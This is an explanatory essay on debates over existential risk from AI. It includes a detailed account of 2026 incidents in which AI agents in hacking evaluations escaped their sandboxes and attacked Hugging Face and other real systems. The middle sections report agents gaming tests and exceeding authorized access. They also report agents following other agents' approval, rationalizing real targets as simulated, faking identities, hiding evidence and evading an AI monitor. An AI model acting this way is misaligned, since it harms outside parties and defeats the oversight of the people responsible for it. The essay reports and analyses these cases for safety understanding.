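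Having many checkpoints can also give a false sense of security. If each of five independent checkpoints has a 70% chance of stopping a catastrophe, all five will fail only about 0.24% of the time. But a single mistake could defeat them all, such as a general failure to recognize that the system is dangerous. If the chance of that mistake is 10%, the chance of total failure is at least 10%, and adding more checkpoints of the same kind won't bring it any lower than that.

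### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of the most serious incident. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. The agent mainly responsible ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Many copies of it were working on separate problems, and each was supposed to work alone and offline. Instead, they got onto the internet, set up a message board where they shared discoveries, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

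The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and these made up 93% of the problems agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already obtained the secret text that counted as an answer. But they had read public documents about the test and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's grader would also check how they had found it. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days, which did not improve their scores.

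Some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorized but took part anyway. One paused over a similar doubt, then resumed when another agent posted its approval. A few stopped working on their own problems and began collecting passwords and access that might help the group. Others called the activity unethical and refused to join.

People had opportunities to stop this earlier. One OpenAI team noticed agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the managers who handled an outage in early July did not know about the board or understand its importance. Staff rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents had a new board. OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed a break-in. The warning did not reach the people who could have acted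 on it, whereas Schmidt had assumed that people who noticed a problem would turn the computers off.

Anthropic reported three cases of its own on July 30, in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and later found a fourth. In all four, the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but an error in the setup had left it connected. The models then worked for between 10 and 34 hours at a time:

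- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise covered it because it shared a name with the fictional target.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it realized that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

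### Bad enclosures or bad behavior

LeCun blames the companies for building bad enclosures. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity. Ng calls the causes of the Hugging Face attack "engineering problems to be solved". He also warns that businesses would like to be able to say "my rogue AI did it".

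The companies' own findings support much of this. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. OpenAI ran its original tests without its usual monitoring and without protections that it uses in its products. When it later tested models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

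Anthropic's interpretation was at first close to LeCun's. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. In September it withdrew that judgment and called the behavior misaligned. It found that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, which it called biased reasoning, and that they had been reckless about harm.

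The most worrying evidence concerns Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the incident and changed what it saw. Stronger signs that its surroundings were real hardly affected its actions, and only unmistakable proof made it stop. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model the same computer outputs without the task history, and these copies were much more likely to recognize that the outputs came from a real system. Mythos 5's statements that it was in a simulation were therefore probably more of a rationalization than the reason for its actions.

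The other models did somewhat better. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to proceed when researchers added hints that nobody had authorized the attack. The internal model had stopped by itself, but this was partly luck, since it continued in most reruns.

LeCun's description is correct only in the narrow sense that the agents pursued the result their training had rewarded. But OpenAI had asked them to exploit a particular piece of software, and some noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was unrelated to it. If "what they've been asked to do" means whatever earns a high score, LeCun is describing the problem that worries people concerned about existential risk. OpenAI's account illustrates the agents' cheating with the example of the boat that circled for points and never finished its race.

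Ng is right that companies should answer for what their agents do, but an agent, unlike a hammer, can act when no one is directing it. Similarly, a dog's owner is responsible if the dog bites someone, even though the dog can bite while the owner is out of the room.

The two interpretations lead to different priorities. LeCun's interpretation implies that companies mainly need better enclosures. Anthropic wants better enclosures too, but it also wants Claude to behave properly when an enclosure fails, because any single layer of protection sometimes fails.

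Training clearly affects how often models misbehave. Anthropic tested eight of its models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none attacked. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to be more willing to cheat attacked in 38% of runs. The UK AI Security Institute gave hacking exercises to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five broke the rules, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thought training methods mattered a great deal.

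This supports Ng's case, because developers can change how they train models. It also counts against the idea that tools automatically obey. OpenAI discovered afterward that one of the training runs behind its research model had rewarded elaborate cheating, which had become more common during the run.

### A task is not a will to survive

The agents of 2026 pursued their assigned tasks or, in some cases, goals they picked up from one another. Neither company reports that a model tried to avoid being switched off. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as the four. In those four, it saw no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. So the incidents include no example of a system resisting shutdown to protect its goal, the part of instrumental convergence that would make mistakes hard to correct.

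The OpenAI agents that collected passwords for the group offer some support for another part of the argument. They were gathering resources useful for many purposes, and no person had told them to. But this happened during hacking tests, where agents are rewarded for gaining access. An agent that plans someone's vacation might not behave this way.

Anthropic used simulated software and data engineering work to test whether the disregard for limits extended beyond hacking. Mythos 5 tried to escape its sandbox in 59% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in none, which suggests that capable models don't inevitably behave this way.

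The finding that Claude hid nothing applies only to the four cases. It does not cover an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorized actions there. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes a test by the institute in which Mythos created fake identities to get people to approve its actions. The model then reportedly tried to conceal evidence by rewriting files to look harmless. The researchers halted the exercise after about an hour, so in that case people noticed the behaviour and were able to stop it.

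Oversight can also fail when a model isn't trying to hide anything. Anthropic uses an AI monitor to review transcripts after the fact, and tested it on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Other monitors that Anthropic had recently built to block escapes caught the behavior reliably.

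People contained all these failures with ordinary measures once they understood what was happening. That is weak evidence for either side about far more capable systems, which might leave less obvious traces but would not necessarily have gone on to do something worse. The incidents do refute the simpler claim that AI causes serious harm only when a person directs it to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because the incidents had made Anthropic less certain.

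### Models that suspect a test

Later Claude models have respected limits much more often. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened enclosure, and in most of them a model had to escape to complete its task. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used passwords or files from outside the enclosure, and that the newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did.

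Anthropic also measured test awareness by examining models' internal activity during a separate set of behavioral tests. An AI judge then scored whether a model was treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critical review of the Mythos 5.2 results, reports the scores.

| Model | Went outside the enclosure | Test awareness affected a choice |
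|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | no figure given |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. Let *q* be the share of scenarios that a model takes for tests, and let *v* be how often it breaks limits when it does or doesn't suspect one. Then:

overall rate = q × v(suspects a test) + (1 − q) × v(does not)

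Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real assignments for tests. If it breaks limits 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 22% of the time when it doesn't, researchers will measure a rate of 3.1%, but the rate in real use will be about 20%. If those two rates are instead 3.4% and 0.4%, respectively, researchers will again measure 3.1%, but the rate in real use will be 0.7%. These inputs are invented, but they show why a low score is hard to interpret without knowing how suspicion changes behavior. The review's main complaint is that Anthropic published neither the direction nor the size of that effect for Mythos 5.2.

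The table gives one reason to think the improvement is at least partly real. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had nearly the same awareness scores, yet Mythos 5.1 went outside the enclosure about six times as often. Awareness alone probably doesn't explain that difference, though the two columns come from different tests.

OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Many people had feared the opposite, that models would behave better when tested. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases and in 5% to 24% of the real ones.

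Models' success on the test seems to have depended most on what they guessed it was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting planted malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing models.

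This is somewhat reassuring about everyday programming, but it does not rule out deceptive alignment. Anthropic concedes in its 2026 risk report that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe and understand more about how people monitor them. Models could also deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities so that a company would release them or watch them less closely, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

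The break-ins suggest that mistaking a real situation for a test can be just as harmful as the reverse. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, where Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third of runs, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, but Mythos 5 had stated the same thing while attacking real systems. A model that readily suspects a test may therefore be more dangerous when the situation is real, unless it behaves the same way in tests and in real situations.

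More realistic tests would help, and Anthropic now bases some of its scenarios on records of real internal work. But OpenAI notes that a test environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Companies can also monitor models in real use, where there is no test to recognize, but they will discover a fault only after a model has acted on it.

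## Whether the risk deserves priority now

Better tests and monitoring take money and talent that people could use for something else. Even if existential risk from AI is real, working on it now could therefore be a poor use of effort, either because the work can wait or because nobody knows how to reduce the risk.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng made his comparison with overpopulation on Mars in a February 2015 interview, which Splinter's *The case against killer robots* reproduces. He saw no realistic path from the software of the time to a machine that turns evil. He said it might happen in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know how to work productively on something so far off, and he was more worried about jobs.

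In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell replied that the time to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. Russell also thought Ng's comparison was wrong, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He instead compared AI to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

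Superintelligence is harder to predict than an asteroid, because nobody can calculate when it will arrive or whether it will do harm. But Russell's point about preparation time still holds. If preparation takes 20 years and human-level AI arrives in 2050, the median date in the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey, work has to start by 2030. For an arrival in 2039, it should have started in 2019.

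The claim that the danger is centuries away is now hard to defend, and Ng relies mostly on other arguments. His doubt that researchers could do productive work on the risk has held up better. In 2015 they had no AI agents whose escapes from a test environment they could study, and Amodei has made a similar point about the models of 2023. Some work was probably better left until later. But researchers now have such agents, so the same reasoning favors doing that work today.

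### Lives and tractability

A rough calculation shows how much the probability matters. In a forecasting experiment, a skeptical group and a concerned group gave median risks of 0.12% and 20% for this century. Suppose that an existential catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, and that a safety program would remove one thousandth of the risk. The expected number of deaths it averts is:

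8 billion × risk × share of the risk removed

At 0.12% the program averts 9,600 expected deaths, and at 20% it averts 1.6 million. Neither figure gives any weight to future generations.

Whether that is a good use of money depends on what else the money could do. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. By that standard, the program would be worth up to $48 million to someone who accepts the lower risk, and up to $8 billion to someone who accepts the higher one. So a skeptic who accepts only the lower risk could still support a modest program.

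The share of the risk that a program removes, its tractability, matters as much as the probability:

| Share of the risk removed | Expected deaths averted at 0.12% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 96,000 | 16 million |
| One thousandth | 9,600 | 1.6 million |
| One millionth | about 10 | 1,600 |

Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% and thinks a program would remove a hundredth of it has 60 times as much reason to fund the program as someone who puts the risk at 20% and thinks the program would remove a millionth of it. People can therefore agree on how much to spend while disagreeing about the size of the risk, or the reverse.

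Nobody has measured how tractable the risk is. Anthropic's newer models leave their test enclosures far less often than Mythos 5 did, which suggests that effort can change how present systems behave. But this does not show how much of the existential risk, if any, that effort removed. Companies also have commercial reasons to fix such faults, and extra money achieves something only if it funds work that would not have happened anyway. A badly designed program could increase the risk, for example by speeding up a race between countries.

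If a risk is small enough, reducing it has little value even when the problem is highly tractable. The *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to a US Senate forum in December 2023, illustrates how one might estimate the chance that AI takes over and wipes out humanity within 100 years. Ng gave less than a 0.1% chance that a leading system goes rogue with a goal that involves wiping out humanity, less than 1% that other AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and less than 1% that it gains the means to kill everyone. Multiplying these gives one in 10 million. At that level, removing one thousandth of the risk would avert less than one expected death, and the program would be worth about $4,000.

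Ng called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable, and the result is very sensitive to them. If each of the three numbers is ten times too low, the risk is one in 10,000. The steps are also not independent, since a system that could get weapons would probably be good at avoiding detection too. Ng wanted the government to pay for more rigorous estimates of this kind, and people on both sides could support that.

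### Counting future generations

Longtermists, who give great weight to how present actions affect the far future, think these sums leave out most of what is at stake. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays in technological progress can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk, as he recalls in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). If humanity could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would take away 1% of that future, and lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would make up for that loss.

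In 2013 Nick Bostrom quantified the argument. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

Many people distrust reasoning that lets a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh everything else. On Bostrom's numbers, a one-in-100-million chance of securing the whole future is better than saving 99 million people for certain. Some philosophers respond that people should ignore very small probabilities, and others that people should be averse to risk. Some thinkers who worry about existential risk are also uncomfortable with this reasoning. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström recalls writing in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" about the prospect of politicians taking Bostrom's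 claim literally.

This objection is weaker when the risk is large. If the risk is 20% and a program removes a thousandth of it, the program has a one in 5,000 chance of saving humanity. Governments routinely pay to prevent accidents less likely than that. If the risk is 0.12%, the chance is about one in 830,000, and the objection is stronger.

Others deny that creating happy people matters in the way that helping existing people does. Thorstad says this view may hold even if the number of future people is astronomical. In his own criticism, he grants for the sake of argument that future lives count fully and disputes the arithmetic.

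He starts with the difference between risk in one century and risk over the whole future. Humanity would have to survive 10 million centuries to reach the end of Bostrom's billion years. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, the risk of extinction would have to stay below about two in a million per century. Longtermists often put the risk this century at 15% to 20%. So even a tiny reduction in risk over the whole future might require making every century about 100,000 times safer, and people today have little influence over most of those centuries.

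Thorstad then considers the other things that could end humanity. Suppose a program lowers AI risk in this century only, and the total risk of extinction is the same in every century. A formula he derives for biological risks applies here too:

lives gained = v × f × b / r

Here *v* is the number of lives per century, *f* is the share of this century's AI risk that the program removes, *b* is that AI risk, and *r* is the total risk per century. Counting only people now alive gives v × f × b, the same calculation as before with *v* at 8 billion. Counting future generations as well therefore multiplies the result by 1/r. This makes the program five times as valuable if the total risk is 20% per century, and a hundred times as valuable if it is 1%.

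The more dangerous longtermists think every century will be, the less future generations add to their case, because if humanity were saved from AI, it would probably soon die out from something else. Thorstad shows how much this can matter with a published estimate that a biosecurity program would cost between 13 cents and $5 per year of life saved. If the total risk is 20% per century and the program helps only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000.

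Thorstad's last correction lowers the estimate of how many people are still to be born. Birth rates are falling in most of the world, and one projection he cites is that at most 20 to 30 billion more people will be born, even without any extinction risk. That is roughly two and a half to four times the current population, and far fewer than 10¹⁶.

Longtermists can reply that humanity may be passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will drop to a permanently low level. Bostrom suggests that aligned superintelligence might lower the risk by helping people avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. If the total risk later fell to one in a million per century, humanity could expect to survive for about a million centuries. Even a 1% chance of such a future would add 10,000 centuries to humanity's expected survival time. Population forecasts are also uncertain, and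 they leave out any digital minds. In the blog post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) rejects Thorstad's conclusion and gives 10⁵² as an example of how many people the future could hold.

This reply restores very large numbers by giving a lot of weight to futures that may be unlikely, which brings back the objection to tiny probabilities. People who put the risk at 20% don't need to settle this dispute, because saving people alive today already gives them a strong reason to act. The dispute matters more to people who put the risk at 0.12% and doubt that much can be done.

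### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom asks what would be best for people alive today and often concludes that they should accept a high risk. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse aging.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If the launch succeeds, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching increases life expectancy when:

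(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The limit is that high mainly because of the assumption about longer lives. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

In practice people could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom's next model weighs the falling risk against the deaths that occur in the meantime. From his equations, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to:

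P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *s* is how fast safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *s* is about 0.105 and it is best to launch when the risk reaches 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes a little over nine years to fall that far. If the risk halves every year, it is best to wait until it is about 3%, which takes about four years from the same starting point.

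A 19% risk to everyone alive amounts to about 1.5 billion expected deaths. In Bostrom's model, that risk is worth taking because about one person in 40 dies during each year of waiting. Someone who accepts this reasoning still has good reason to fund safety work, because faster safety work allows people to launch sooner and at a lower risk.

More elaborate versions change the waiting time but not the general result. Valuing distant years less usually favors a later launch, as does disliking gambles with one's life. Expecting a much better quality of life favors an earlier one. Bostrom also argues that safety researchers will make the fastest progress once they can study the finished system. He therefore often recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

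Bostrom acknowledges that his analysis leaves out future generations, whose interests make existential risk central, and postpones what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether digital minds have moral status. He notes that old, sick and poor people would generally benefit from an earlier launch than young and comfortable people would. Nobody fully controls the timing, and a badly run pause could push the work into secret or military projects or turn into a permanent ban. He concludes that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

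They also assume that death rates fall as soon as a launch succeeds. Bostrom himself expects slow medical gains from systems just short of human level, because new treatments must go through trials and then reach patients worldwide. If some of those delays remained after superintelligence arrived, there would be less reason to hurry.

Häggström finds the attitude in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. He admits that Bostrom states his assumptions, but says this lets Bostrom present a case for haste and then disown it as a mere calculation. He also thinks the models leave out what people want. He suspects most people would reject outright a gamble on living to 1,000 if it carried any substantial chance of killing everyone within a few years, and many care about future generations. Above all, he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence,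 a requirement Bostrom's paper does not discuss.

The complaint that Bostrom disowns his conclusion is a little unfair, since he explains clearly what he has left out. The point about consent is much stronger, because it holds even if all of his numbers are right. In Bostrom's own comparison to surgery, a surgeon who believes an operation would extend a patient's life still needs the patient's consent.

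Bostrom's two arguments lead to very different conclusions about how long to delay AI. Waiting even millions of years could be worthwhile if future generations count fully, but waiting more than about a decade is often too long if only people now alive count. The difference has little to do with computer science or with how dangerous AI is.

### Attention, money and law

Many critics object more to the effect of discussing existential risk than to the estimates of it. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called the subject a diversion from the harm AI companies are doing now, and Thorstad has also argued that discussing it risks distracting from such harm. Marcus thinks the constant focus on the end of the world has made existing problems worse.

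Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, break the distraction argument into parts. Talk of existential risk supposedly distracts people from present harm by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, helping companies direct discussion toward the future, and leading politicians to legislate for future systems.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for most of the argument that existential risk distracts from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings of extinction. Executives in other industries have long been influential, and they usually played risks down, as tobacco companies did. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems and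 vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. For example, removing biased material from training data may reduce present harm but do little about existential risk, so people have to decide how much of this work to do.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on the public in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five news items about existential risk, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, or how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

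Reading about existential risk made participants rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, it made them rate AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, where participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

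These results are good evidence against the idea that people who start to worry about extinction stop worrying about bias. But the experiments measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines. A person can worry about both risks at once, while legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets to divide between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's finding about individuals but regards the effect on funding, expertise and regulation as an open question.

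In his Senate statement, Ng said that leaders in Congress and the White House had limited capacity to deal with AI, and that talk of catastrophe might distract them from products that were actually risky. He added that such talk was discouraging students from entering the field.

Existing law suggests that lawmakers can address both kinds of risk without choosing between them. Constantin (2026) points out in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that a single paragraph of the European Union's AI Act lists cyberattacks, disinformation and serious accidents alongside loss of human control and models that copy themselves. But this doesn't show how regulators will divide their staff between these risks.

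There is less evidence about money. Swoboda and colleagues cite continued funding for groups that work on AI ethics, but those groups might have received more if donors had never heard of existential risk. The donors might instead have given the money to something unrelated to AI. To find out, researchers would have to track what particular funders cut when they began to pay for work on existential risk.

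Work on AI's present harms overlaps with work on existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harm AI does today can worsen other existential risks. Work on keeping AI agents inside their test environments would have protected Hugging Face in 2026 and might also help with far more capable systems.

People who want the public to act on existential risk may have a practical reason to talk about more immediate threats. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. Message tests on 1,063 people supported the view that concern rises when messages deal with closer threats, such as losing a job or damage to relationships and mental health.

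### Who gains from the warnings

Ng also accuses companies of encouraging fear for their own benefit. According to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he said in New Delhi that warnings bring publicity, persuade investors that a company's technology must be very powerful, and encourage governments to restrict the free models that compete with expensive ones. In 2023 he had told the Senate forum that large companies wanted rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, and that some nonprofits and speakers also profited from fear. According to Asianet Newsable, the investor Steve Eisman made a similar accusation in September 2026. He said that AI companies have no lasting advantage over competitors and are trying to "manufacture a crisis" that will lead to regulation.

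These motives are plausible, but commercial interest can also lead executives to oppose a slowdown. Asianet Newsable also reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected calls for a broad slowdown, and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said competition and liability already give companies enough reason to be careful. Nvidia sells more chips when AI companies expand quickly, so if commercial interest is a reason to discount Amodei's warnings, it is also a reason to discount Huang's reassurance.

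The charge that the warnings were coordinated is weaker still. Ng called those that followed Coxon's resignation a "wave of PR", but Constantin writes that The Next Web's own reporting found people imitating one another and no sign of an organized campaign. Swoboda and colleagues add that frightening the public is a risky strategy for a company, since it could lead to stricter rules on the products it already sells.

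A warning is weaker evidence when the speaker has another motive for giving it. Suppose AI companies would issue warnings 90% of the time if the risk were serious, and 60% of the time even if it were not, because warnings bring publicity. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the risk was serious should raise that estimate to only about 14% after hearing a warning. If the companies would warn equally often in either case, the warning should not change the estimate.

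But readers can discount a company's warning without treating it as evidence that the risk is small. The discount also doesn't apply to arguments and evidence that other people can check. Bostrom published his case in 2014 as an academic, and the typical AI researcher in Grace's survey, which promoted no product, did not consider the risk negligible. Anyone can examine the records that OpenAI and Anthropic have published of the 2026 break-ins, though outsiders have to trust the companies about what they left out.

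Ng's concern about regulatory capture is more useful for judging proposed laws. A licensing system that only the largest companies could afford would protect them from competitors whether or not AI threatens humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend liability for AI agents, which would make those same companies pay for the damage their systems do.

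## What evidence would change each side's mind

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people with widely differing estimates of existential risk from AI to find out why they disagreed and what evidence would bring them closer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the exercise an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to describe each other's views fairly and then look for evidence that would change their own.

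### Eight weeks of argument

The experiment had 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The two groups therefore did not represent philosophers and computer scientists. The organizers picked people because they disagreed, so the results don't show how common either view is.

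An outcome counted as an existential catastrophe only if humanity died out, or if its population stayed below one million or its yearly output stayed below $1 trillion for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it leaves out a world in which billions of people live permanently under the control of machines.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They read background material, argued on an online forum and held about 35 moderated video calls. Each call paired one skeptic with one concerned participant, who each had to summarize the other's view.

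All this work changed the two groups' estimates very little. The skeptics' median estimate of the risk by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six explained that governments and the public had taken AI risk more seriously since the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the skeptics' arguments. Another, who had hardly become more optimistic, went from 65% to 55% after deciding that AI might take over without killing everyone, an outcome the study's definition did not count.

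Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement, because each group could state most of the other's best arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that the skeptics didn't mention the concerned group's argument that survival requires many things to go right.

That omission matters because the two groups calculated in opposite directions. Skeptics listed what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, so each added step made extinction look less likely, while concerned participants listed what would have to go right for humanity to survive. If five things must go right and each has an 80% chance, humanity has only a 33% chance of surviving. Neither calculation is wrong in itself, but each assumes something about what happens if nobody does anything special.

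Another reader of the announcement thought the result counted heavily against the concerned. The reader wrote that long arguments about the future have a poor record, and that one that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough to overcome it. This is a fair reason for the concerned to be less confident, but superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that typically closed within months. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades.

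### How to score a crux

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organizers turned the most promising into 33 questions that people answered in about ten minutes each, and four that they studied for about an hour. Nearly all concerned events that could happen by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened.

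A good crux is an event that would change people's estimates substantially and is reasonably likely to happen. If AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first, the median skeptic's estimate of existential risk from AI would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the skeptics gave that only about a 0.2% chance, so this scenario scored poorly as a crux.

The score for one person, which Rosenberg and colleagues call the value of information, is:

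value = P(C) × D(p₁, p) + P(not C) × D(p₀, p)

C is the event and *p* is the person's present estimate of the risk. The estimate becomes p₁ if the event happens and p₀ if it doesn't. D measures how far the new estimate is from the old one:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

An event scores zero if learning whether it happened would leave the estimate unchanged. The highest possible score goes to an oracle that reveals whether AI will cause the catastrophe. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 20% gives an event a 35% chance, and would move to 28% if it happened and 15.7% if it didn't. That event would score about 2% as high as the oracle, similar to the concerned group's better cruxes.

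A separate score measures how much closer two people should expect their views to be once they know the answer to a question. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant. Their example question is whether independent evaluators will find that AI has certain dangerous abilities.

| | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap in percentage points |
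|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't by the end of 2030 | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave this finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. Combining these gives about 22%, and weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, estimate 21.48. By their estimate, one of the best cruxes anyone found would narrow the 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points on average.

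The gap would grow if evaluators found the abilities, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. It shrinks on average only because both thought evaluators were more likely to find nothing, which would reassure Yael.

A very confident person also cannot consistently expect to change their mind much, because a consistent forecaster's present estimate is the average of the estimates they might hold after seeing future evidence, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%.

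For both groups, the most informative event by 2030 would be a change of mind among people like themselves. If at least three of five named alignment researchers said they had halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change. Skeptics cared more about whether superforecasters became worried. Participants probably assumed that people whose reasoning they trusted would change their minds only for good reasons, and weren't simply planning to copy them.

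### Why the same facts can leave people apart

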